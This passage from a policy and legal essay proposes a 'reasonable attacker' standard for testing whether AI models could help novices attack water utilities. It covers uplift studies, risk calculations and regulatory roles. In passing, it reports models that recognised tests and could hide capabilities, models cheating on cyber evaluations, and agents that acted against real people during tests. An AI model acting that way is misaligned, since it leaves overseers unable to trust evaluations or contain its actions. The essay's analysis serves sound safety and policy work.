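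A company may still release a model that has reached a threshold. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced Astra had reached its Critical level, it still planned a broad release but at first limited the most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers. Whether such a release is acceptable depends largely on how hard it is for everyone else to get past the safeguards.

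### Uplift studies

A model can perform well on its own and still be of little use to a novice who does not know what to ask. Uplift studies directly test how much a model helps people. Researchers randomly assign participants to use either an AI model or only existing resources, such as a search engine, and compare how well the two groups do the same task. These studies come closest to the evidence a court needs to establish causation, because the group without the model shows what an attacker could have done without it.

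In one such comparison, AISI asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan as those who used the internet alone, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. What that means in practice depends on how well people do without AI. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54 per cent with a model. If only 2 per cent had succeeded, it would mean about 9 per cent. (Both starting rates are invented.)

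Someone with a feasible plan still has to carry it out. AISI scored the plans against a list of essential components and tested some of them in a laboratory. In separate internal studies, novices with a model could complete difficult laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The link between use and success is weaker evidence of uplift, because the people who used the model most may also have been the most determined.

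Running these studies with real attacks would be illegal, so researchers have to use substitutes. They also have to choose whom to recruit. Undergraduates who spend an afternoon on a task may gain less from a model than a criminal who practises with it for months, or more than an expert who already knows what to do.

### From test results to a tolerable risk

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, criticise the companies' thresholds for relying too heavily on capability tests and narrow scenarios. They want numerical thresholds that show when a model is nearing an intolerable risk. They also found that some companies, including Nvidia and Cohere, acknowledged cyber risk but had set no threshold for it.

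Their proposal is to combine the evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events in which the probability of each event depends on those before it. Suppose an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of defeating a model's safeguards, and a 50 per cent chance of breaching the target with its help. Without the model, the chance of a breach is 5 per cent. The overall chance is then

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.185

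The model raises the number of successful attacks from 5 to 18.5 in every 100 attempts. If a new jailbreak raised the first figure to 60 per cent, 32 in every 100 attempts would succeed. A fuller network could include the number of people who try, which may also rise as attacks become easier. Jackson and colleagues apply the idea to phishing, in which criminals use deceptive messages to get passwords or money, partly because there is more data on it than on rarer attacks.

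With this method, experts have to state their assumptions, so two who reach different conclusions can find out which number they disagree on. The method can't supply missing evidence, and somebody still has to decide whether 18.5 successes are too many.

NIST's draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (July 2024, second draft January 2025), has run into the same problem. It advises developers to consider how people might misuse a planned model, measure the risk, and have adequate safeguards in place before release. But it leaves each developer to decide how much misuse risk to tolerate, and some commenters asked how to do that. American statutes and bills that refer to a "material" or "unreasonable" risk leave a similar gap.

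### Why the tests can mislead

AISI's testers are probably better at finding jailbreaks than most criminals, but criminals have more time and can share what they find. Real cases show that some attacks no longer require much skill. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with little technical ability who used an AI coding agent in 2025 to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms of up to $500,000. Later that year Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI for 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in a spying campaign. These cases don't show how many other attackers tried and gave up, whereas testers can at least count the people who give up during a test.

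Results also depend on how hard the testers try. AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around one model, which raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. In a similar comparison, AISI's best set-up reached a 25 per cent success rate with 13 per cent of the computing budget a basic one needed. An attacker who found such an improvement could cut the computing cost of an attack almost eightfold without waiting for a new model. AISI has since found that larger budgets also change how capable models appear. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are therefore evidence only about the set-up and budget AISI gave it.

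Some models can tell when they are being tested. AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a closed test environment, and despite precautions it worked out the institute's name and identified one of the people running the test. A model that recognised a test could hide what it can do. AISI has confirmed that models can do this when told to, though by the end of 2025 it had not caught one doing so unprompted. Its methods for detecting the behaviour worked less well on complicated tasks, which matter most for cyberattacks.

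Cheating can distort results in the other direction, because a model that reaches the goal through a flaw in the test may look better at hacking than it is. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The line between cheating and real hacking is not always clear. The models in Zero Energy exploited a router that AISI had misconfigured, and real companies make that kind of mistake too.

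AISI used to give agents internet access in some cyber tests because an attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents used that access to act against real people and organisations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk tests, then tightened internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. The new controls protect outsiders, but they also deny agents some of what a criminal's agent could use, so the tests may now overstate the effort a real attack would take.

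## A reasonable attacker standard for AI, drafted from the cases

Testers can measure how much effort an attack takes, but somebody still has to decide how much effort a defence should withstand. Courts, regulators and laboratories have handled that decision differently in eight settings.

| Setting | Assumed attacker | Assumed effort | What counts as passing | Who decides, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
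| Data breaches | Any hacker the company could foresee | Not fixed | The security a reasonable company would have had | A court or regulator, usually after a breach |
| Anonymised data | A competent "motivated intruder" | Research and inquiries, with no set hours or budget | Nobody is identifiable by means reasonably likely to be used | The organisation, before release; a regulator or tribunal can review it |
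| Nuclear plants | A trained, armed group, perhaps with inside help | Secret numbers and weapons | Guards can defeat the group with "high assurance" | The NRC, before an attack |
| Safes and smartcards | Professional testers | Minutes with tools, or points for time, skill and equipment | The easiest attack found takes enough time or scores enough points | A laboratory, before sale |
| Medicine bottles | Children aged 42 to 51 months | Ten minutes, with a demonstration halfway | At least 80 per cent of children fail and 90 per cent of older adults succeed | Testers applying a federal rule, before sale |
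| Bombings and guns | The actual criminal | Whatever the criminal spent | The defendant owed no duty, took reasonable care or did not cause the harm | Judges and juries, after the crime |
| Lawsuits against AI developers | The actual user | Whatever the user spent | The same as for bombings and guns | Judges and juries, after the harm |
| Frontier AI laws | Mostly unstated | Mostly unstated | Usually, publishing a safety framework and following it | The developer first, then an official or court |

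In all eight settings, a defence can be good enough even if a determined attacker could defeat it. A safe keeps its rating although a burglar could open it in a weekend, and a nuclear plant keeps its licence even though an army could overrun it. Someone therefore has to decide which attacks a careful defender need not withstand. The decision depends partly on what attackers are likely to do and partly on what is fair to ask of the defender, which is why the NRC considered which weapons private guards can lawfully carry.

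The settings differ most in when somebody describes the attacker. The NRC and the laboratories describe the attacker before running a test, whereas a court usually learns about the attacker from the attack and has to work out what a careful company would have expected. Exact pass marks are public for safes, bottles and smartcards, where one failure usually does limited damage. The numbers for nuclear plants are secret, and most frontier AI laws have no numbers for the attacker. Attackers also improve at different speeds. Four-year-olds are probably no better at opening bottles than they were in 1995, while each new AI model can make it cheaper to break into a network.

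### A draft for water utilities

The draft below is a proposal, not existing law, and covers one class of target. It uses a fixed attacker, as laboratory tests do, and adds the regular reassessment that the ICO expects and a second test for legitimate users, like the one for medicine bottles.

> A developer may release a model if a reasonable attacker, using reasonable effort, could not use it to take control of the pumps or chemical dosing at a well-run water utility. This attacker works alone, has the security skills of a recent computer science graduate and has never worked with industrial equipment. The attacker has six weeks, $10,000 to spend on tools or advice, the same access to the model as the public, every published method of defeating its safeguards, and no password or accomplice at the utility. A well-run utility keeps its control equipment off the public internet, requires one-time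 codes for remote access, installs security updates within 30 days and has staff who respond to alarms. Independent testers must show with 95 per cent confidence that no more than 1 in 1,000 such attackers would succeed. They must repeat the test every six months, and within 30 days of a major change to the model or the discovery of a new way around its safeguards. The developer must also show that verified utility staff can use the model to complete at least 90 per cent of a fixed list of ordinary security tasks.

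Developers, testers and judges could dispute every figure here, but they would be arguing about the same attacker. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, finds that developers often leave the attacker unstated or describe one inconsistently. Zhang wants them to specify six things about the attacker before testing: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Medical researchers similarly publish their analysis plan before a trial so that they cannot pick a more flattering measure after seeing the results.

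The draft's budget of six weeks and $10,000 matches an attacker level that other researchers use. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a low-level attacker with $1,000 and several days, one to three mid-level attackers with about $10,000, and a team of ten professionals with $1 million and several months. The draft assumes one mid-level attacker. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends testing a model's abilities with about as much effort as "a motivated bad actor" would make, but doesn't specify how much that is. The draft's budget is arbitrary, like the 15-minute standard for a safe, but testers can apply it. Google DeepMind also suggests giving testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because real attackers may try harder than testers do.

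*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works out a similar approach in more detail. Its attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends over two weeks on an attempt. Hired testers try to get a model to answer a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long they take. A separate team measures how much time an attacker would lose to account bans, and the developer adds that to the total. The developer then estimates how many attackers would persist for that long and how many would succeed.

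As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people a year consider an attack that takes ten weeks without AI, and 50 of them would persist that long. A model without safeguards cuts the time to four weeks, and 200 would persist. If the model has safeguards that take five weeks to defeat, the total is nine weeks and 60 would persist. The safeguards reduce the number of additional attempts due to the model from 150 to 10. The method depends heavily on knowing how patient attackers are, and Clymer and colleagues rely partly on surveys of experts for such judgments.

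Their developer also keeps testing after release and acts before the estimated risk exceeds a limit. They assume fixing a problem takes a month, so the developer has to forecast the risk a month ahead, including what would happen if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. The draft's 30-day retest is weaker because an attacker could use a new jailbreak throughout those 30 days.

The numerical pass mark is more controversial. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, chose a limit stated in words because they thought nobody could yet evaluate a numerical risk threshold reliably. Their test is whether the model lets a non-expert perform as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level of skill. Testers could check that with far fewer attempts than a numerical pass mark would need, but the result would not show how many attacks on a water utility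 would succeed.

A regulator could publish the pass mark and a description of the attacker but keep the test network secret, so that developers could not train a model to fail on that particular network.

### Testing a model against the utility

Attackers already target American water systems. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that a coordinated attack in several states in July 2026 led some utilities to issue boil-water notices and switch to manual operation. In August, according to *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026), the NSA, the FBI and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts to prepare attacks on Siemens controllers, which run pumps in the water and energy industries.

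The security company Frenos tested how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems. Three produced successful plans in roughly 90 per cent of attempts, according to Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*. Three others that the researchers considered frontier models did so in only 17.9 to 31.9 per cent. Frenos did not name the models, and its co-founder thought better supporting software could have improved the results. But producing a plan is easier than carrying it out, so we cannot tell from these figures whether a model would pass the draft standard.

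Suppose instead that a developer hires 60 people who fit the description of the attacker. They work independently against a copy of a well-run utility, and all of them fail. If the true chance of success is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 60 attempts, the bound is 4.9 per cent. If 500 such attackers try each year, up to 24 could still succeed on average. The table shows how the bound falls with more testing. The figure of 500 attackers is invented, and the cost covers only the $10,000 that each tester may spend, not six weeks of wages.

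| Attempts, all failures | Upper bound on the success rate | Successes a year among 500 attackers, at most | Testers' budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 24 | $600,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5 | $3 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | One every two years | $30 million |

The developer therefore needs about 3,000 attempts with no successes to meet the draft's pass mark. A single success would raise the number to about 4,700. If each attempt takes one person six weeks, 3,000 attempts would take almost 350 years of work, so a regulator would probably have to accept other evidence.

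Testers could reduce the number of attempts they need by splitting the attack into two stages. One group tries to defeat the safeguards, and another attacks the utility with an unrestricted model. If each stage succeeds no more than 3.2 per cent of the time, the whole attack succeeds no more than 0.1 per cent of the time. About 115 failed attempts at each stage, with no successes, would support that conclusion, or 230 in all. But this works only if attackers who defeat the safeguards are no better than average at the rest of the attack, and if nobody succeeds with only the harmless-looking help that the safeguards allow.

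The shortcut also requires both stages to be difficult. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's Zero Energy network in every run, so its safeguards would have to provide almost all the protection for a similar network. At the hypothetical price of $200 an hour used earlier, the draft's attacker could buy 50 hours of expert help, and an AISI expert needed little more than seven hours to defeat one well-protected system's safeguards. A current frontier model might therefore fail the standard. But Zero Energy had no pumps and no staff responding to the attack, so only a test on a realistic utility could show whether it would.

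The bound also depends on the tests being independent. Sixty testers who learned from the same textbook may all miss the same weakness, and running one AI agent 3,000 times provides less evidence than hiring 3,000 different people. Once a real attacker publishes a working method, many others can succeed with it. The bound doesn't account for this change because it describes attackers who work like the testers.

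Even a correct success rate does not show how much harm to expect. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) stresses that measuring a model's capabilities alone cannot reveal the risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also estimates the number of attackers and the damage from each successful attack. In simplified form, the expected yearly harm is

N × p × H

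where N is the number of attempts, p the chance of success and H the harm from a success. The invented attack on the regional water company did $2 billion of harm. With 500 attempts a year and a success rate of 1 in 1,000, the expected harm would be $1 billion a year. A legislature that expected so many attackers would need a stricter pass mark or better-defended utilities.

### Absolute success and uplift

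The draft uses an absolute test, which limits how often attackers succeed with the model. An uplift test would limit how much the model improves their chances, and a model can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the absolute test allows a success rate of up to 0.1 per cent, and the uplift test allows the model to double an attacker's chances at most. The rates below are invented.

| Utility | Success without the model | Success with the model | Extra successes from 500 attempts | Absolute test | Uplift test |
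|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well defended | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.2 | Pass | Fail |
| Badly defended | 20% | 22% | 10 | Fail | Pass |

The model makes attacks on the well-defended utility five times as likely to succeed, but successful attacks there remain very rare. It causes 50 times as many extra breaches at the badly defended utility as at the well-defended one, even though attackers hardly need it there. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

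A court has a different reason to care about the ratio, which is causation. If everyone who would succeed without the model also succeeds with it, the model accounts for 80 per cent of breaches at the well-defended utility and 9 per cent at the other. The well-defended utility could probably prove that its breach would not have happened but for the model, and the badly defended one probably could not, even though the model passed the absolute test at the first and failed it at the second.

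*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) suggests asking separately whether a model can do something harmful at all, how well it does so compared with other methods, and whether anyone actually uses it that way. A tester could similarly report success rates with and without the model. A regulator deciding on a release and a judge deciding on causation could then each use the comparison that suits their decision.

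### States and other strong attackers

The worst attackers may be governments with far more than $10,000 to spend. Investigators suspect that groups linked to Iran were behind the summer's attacks on water systems (David Jones, 2026, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign against US water systems*). A model could meet the draft standard and still be very useful to such a group.

The best reply is that "reasonable" describes the limit of the developer's duty, not the attacker's character. The NRC limits the duties of nuclear plant operators in the same way. Under the draft, a developer must guard against state hackers who spend $10,000 attacking an exposed utility, but not against a state that assigns a hundred specialists to the job.

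This partly reflects the limits of what testers can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but may not match states, whose abilities are secret. Zhang notes that Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. If a developer cannot rule out that its model would help a state, it should not get a certificate implying that it has.

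States might also find it easier to attack directly than to spend months getting dangerous abilities out of a model. But they may make that effort if the model offers them something new or saves enough money. Intelligence agencies could run a second, classified test with a stronger attacker, much as the NRC keeps its most sensitive numbers secret. Without such a test, the draft standard leaves it to the utility's defenders to stop the most capable attackers.

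### When every attacker has AI

A new model's uplift shrinks as other models improve, because attackers can do more without it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what cheap tools can already do. It recommends light checks for models well below the frontier and the most intensive testing for those beyond it. This makes sense for a single release, since blocking a model protects nobody if attackers can easily use an equivalent one.

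Judging a model by the risk it adds makes less sense for a series of releases than for a single one. Suppose attackers without AI succeed 0.01 per cent of the time, and each of ten successive models raises the rate by 0.05 percentage points. If every developer compares its model with the previous one, all ten satisfy a limit of 0.1 points, yet the success rate rises to 0.51 per cent, 51 times its starting level. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of this "boiling frog" effect. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require the new system to be at least as safe overall. This works for railways because it stops risk from rising, whereas a rule that allows each new AI model to add a little risk lets the total grow with every release.

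Competition makes the problem worse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies take into account the risk from models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparisons with a developer's previous downloadable models a "slippery slope". Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing new models only with older AI can make intolerable risks seem normal.

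An absolute pass mark avoids this, because a rival's release does not change it. But a developer could then fail for offering help that attackers can already download for free. A regulator could record the failure and still permit the release, explaining publicly that blocking it would achieve little. The record would keep the measurement accurate even when a ban is pointless, and it would show utilities that they can no longer rely on the models' limits.

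### Models that developers cannot recall

Retesting a model every six months helps only if the developer can still act on the result. A developer that hosts its model can add a filter, close accounts or withdraw the model, but one that has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can do none of these. Goemans and colleagues conclude that a safety argument for such a model needs more foresight.

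A developer planning to publish weights should therefore have to pass a harder test before release. Testers would remove the safeguards, retrain the model for hacking as an attacker might, and use a larger budget to allow for better tools later. If the cost of a successful attack halves every six months, the draft's $10,000 attacker could afford an attack that costs $80,000 at release after 18 months. If utilities needed three years to improve their defences, the test budget would have to be $640,000.

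The rate of decline is invented, and nobody can reliably predict the real one. The cost of an attack could also rise, because defenders use the same models to find and repair weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum points out that what counts as an advanced capability today may become common defensive practice. But a developer that guesses wrong can correct the mistake only if the model is hosted, not if the weights have been published. Publishing weights therefore justifies a larger safety margin, even if it keeps some useful models from being freely available.

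### Utilities with different defences

Many real utilities do not resemble the one in the draft. The draft assumes that the utility's systems cannot be reached from the public internet, but Kovacs (2026) reports in *CISA: Over 100 Internet-Exposed Water Systems Targeted in July Cyberattacks* that attackers had found at least 100 water systems that could be. Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky (2026) call for stronger defences at large utilities and hands-on help for small ones in *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems*.

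Attackers tend to choose weak targets, so a model could pass the test and still contribute to most of the attacks that happen. Testing against the weakest utility would not solve this. If attackers without AI succeed against that utility a fifth of the time, every model would exceed a limit of 1 in 1,000, including one that provides no help.

Using two targets is better. The absolute limit would apply to the well-run utility, where an attacker has little chance without the model. For a typical small utility, testers would instead estimate how many extra attacks would succeed because of the model. A large number need not block the release, but the developer might have to delay it while the government and the utilities fix the most common weaknesses.

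The defences assumed in the test also affect who is responsible. If an attacker gets in because a utility ignored a standard precaution, the developer can argue that the real utility was less well defended than the one in the test. That argument is fair only if utilities can afford the precaution. Many have too few staff and too little money, so a demanding description of a "well-run" utility could excuse developers from harm they could have foreseen.

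### Rescorla's case against stopping misuse

In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Eric Rescorla (2026) argues that it is "not practical to prevent model misuse by sophisticated users". Safeguards on hosted models are modestly effective, but researchers keep finding ways around them. Sophisticated attackers can also use downloadable models, which lose little of their ability when somebody removes the safeguards. Rescorla thinks safeguards on hosted models at best push these attackers to slightly less capable models that they must run on their own equipment.

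Restricting downloadable models would not help much either, because many capable ones are already available and criminals are unlikely to obey a ban. The Frenos results support part of this argument. The best foreign downloadable model succeeded in 36.2 per cent of its attempts to plan an attack, compared with 5.2 per cent for the best American one. An American release rule would not directly control the foreign model, which is the more dangerous of the two.

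Rescorla would therefore concentrate on limiting the damage. For cyberattacks, that means first improving the software in critical systems, including water and power, and in widely used open-source projects. Government could identify the most important systems, coordinate the work and help pay for it.

The draft's attacker, who has $10,000 and no experience of industrial equipment, is less sophisticated than the ones Rescorla has in mind and may well give up if the best models refuse. A delay of a few months can also matter, because utilities can use that time to install updates. But this reply weakens as downloadable models improve and become easier to use. The attacker can rent a lot of computing power for $10,000, and may find a model whose safeguards somebody else has already removed.

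Rescorla's priorities are also compatible with the draft standard, since a model can pass more easily when utilities are better defended. Disconnecting control equipment from the internet protects against every model, including those whose developers ignore the standard. If a legislature had to choose, hardening water systems would probably be the better investment. Testing models still helps because it shows utilities how much time they have to prepare.

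### Preventing misuse and preserving use

Every restriction on attackers affects some legitimate users too. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and suggest estimating it by multiplying two ratios. The value ratio compares the harm from misuse with the benefit of legitimate use:

(number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

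The targetedness ratio compares how strongly a restriction affects each group:

(share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (average effect on a misuse ÷ average effect on a use)

If the product is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than it costs in lost benefits. (Elsewhere in the paper they define targetedness the other way up, but the product makes sense only in this form.)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 500 attackers and 1 million legitimate users ask a model for help with computer security each year. An attacker does $2 million of harm on average, and a legitimate user gains $2,000. Total harm is $1 billion and total benefit is $2 billion, so the value ratio is 0.5. A precise filter stops 80 per cent of the attackers and 2 per cent of the legitimate users. If everyone a filter stops loses all of the model's help and cannot get it elsewhere, the product for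 the precise filter is 0.5 × (80 ÷ 2) = 20. A crude filter stops 90 per cent of the attackers but also 60 per cent of the legitimate users. Its product is 0.5 × (90 ÷ 60) = 0.75, so it makes society worse off even though it stops more attackers.

The draft includes a test with utility staff because a developer could pass the attacker test with a crude filter that refuses every question about industrial equipment. Engineers who repair weaknesses also ask such questions, so refusing them could make utilities easier to attack. The draft does not measure the loss to everyone else, such as students and independent researchers, who might find it harder than utility staff to prove that they have a good reason to ask.

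Developers can do more than answer or refuse a request. *Navigating Dual-Use* (2024), by the AI security testing company Irregular, lists five options: allow the request, allow and monitor it, allow it after verifying the user, refuse and monitor, or refuse. Irregular recommends some verification for expert-level requests that could serve attack or defence, because fewer people need this help and many of them work for known organisations. A water engineer could then get help that an anonymous customer could not. American law already sets a similar standard for banks, which must form a "reasonable belief" that they know each customer's identity. Criminals do get past such checks, so testers should include stolen and borrowed accounts among the attacker's methods.

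Anderljung and Hazell think restrictions on AI capabilities are easiest to justify when misuse could do great harm, the restriction is well targeted, and measures later in the process are not enough. An attack on a city's water could clearly do great harm, and verification can make a restriction fairly well targeted. Whether later measures are enough depends on the utility. The case for restricting a model is stronger while many utilities remain exposed and should weaken as their defenses improve.

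### Three roles for the standard

A legislature could make the draft a release rule, so that a developer may not release a model that fails. The decision would come before any harm, as approval does under the MONITOR Act. A fixed attacker and pass mark would also give developers clearer notice than an order to take "reasonable care". For downloadable models, this is the only one of the three roles in which the draft would reliably apply before the developer loses control. But a badly chosen pass mark would either block useful models or let dangerous ones through across the whole industry, and testers cannot yet show that an attacker's success rate is below 1 in 1,000 at an acceptable cost.

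If passing the test were a safe harbour, it would protect the developer from negligence claims. This would encourage testing without preventing anyone from releasing a model, much as Ohio encourages companies to adopt a recognised security framework. The protection should cover only claims that releasing the model was careless, and only while the latest test is current. Otherwise, the developer in the earlier water case could pass in January, ignore an alert about a dangerous customer in March and escape liability. A broad safe harbour would also leave victims to bear the loss if testers had missed an easy attack.

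The third role needs no new statute. A court could treat the test as evidence of care, as it treats industry custom, and could still find that the whole industry had tested badly. Releasing a model without restrictions after it failed the test would be strong evidence of carelessness. A pass would help the developer, though less if its testers had little time or if the attack used a method that was already public. Comparing success with and without the model would also help the court decide causation, which a pass or fail result alone cannot do.

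The draft's mistakes are easiest to correct if it is used as evidence, because a poor choice of attacker would affect one case rather than every release. But this use also gives developers the weakest reason to test, since a bad result could help a victim sue them. A legislature could fix that by requiring developers to run the test and publish the results, without yet banning models that fail. Regulators would then learn what the tests cost and how often models fail before deciding whether to make the pass mark binding.
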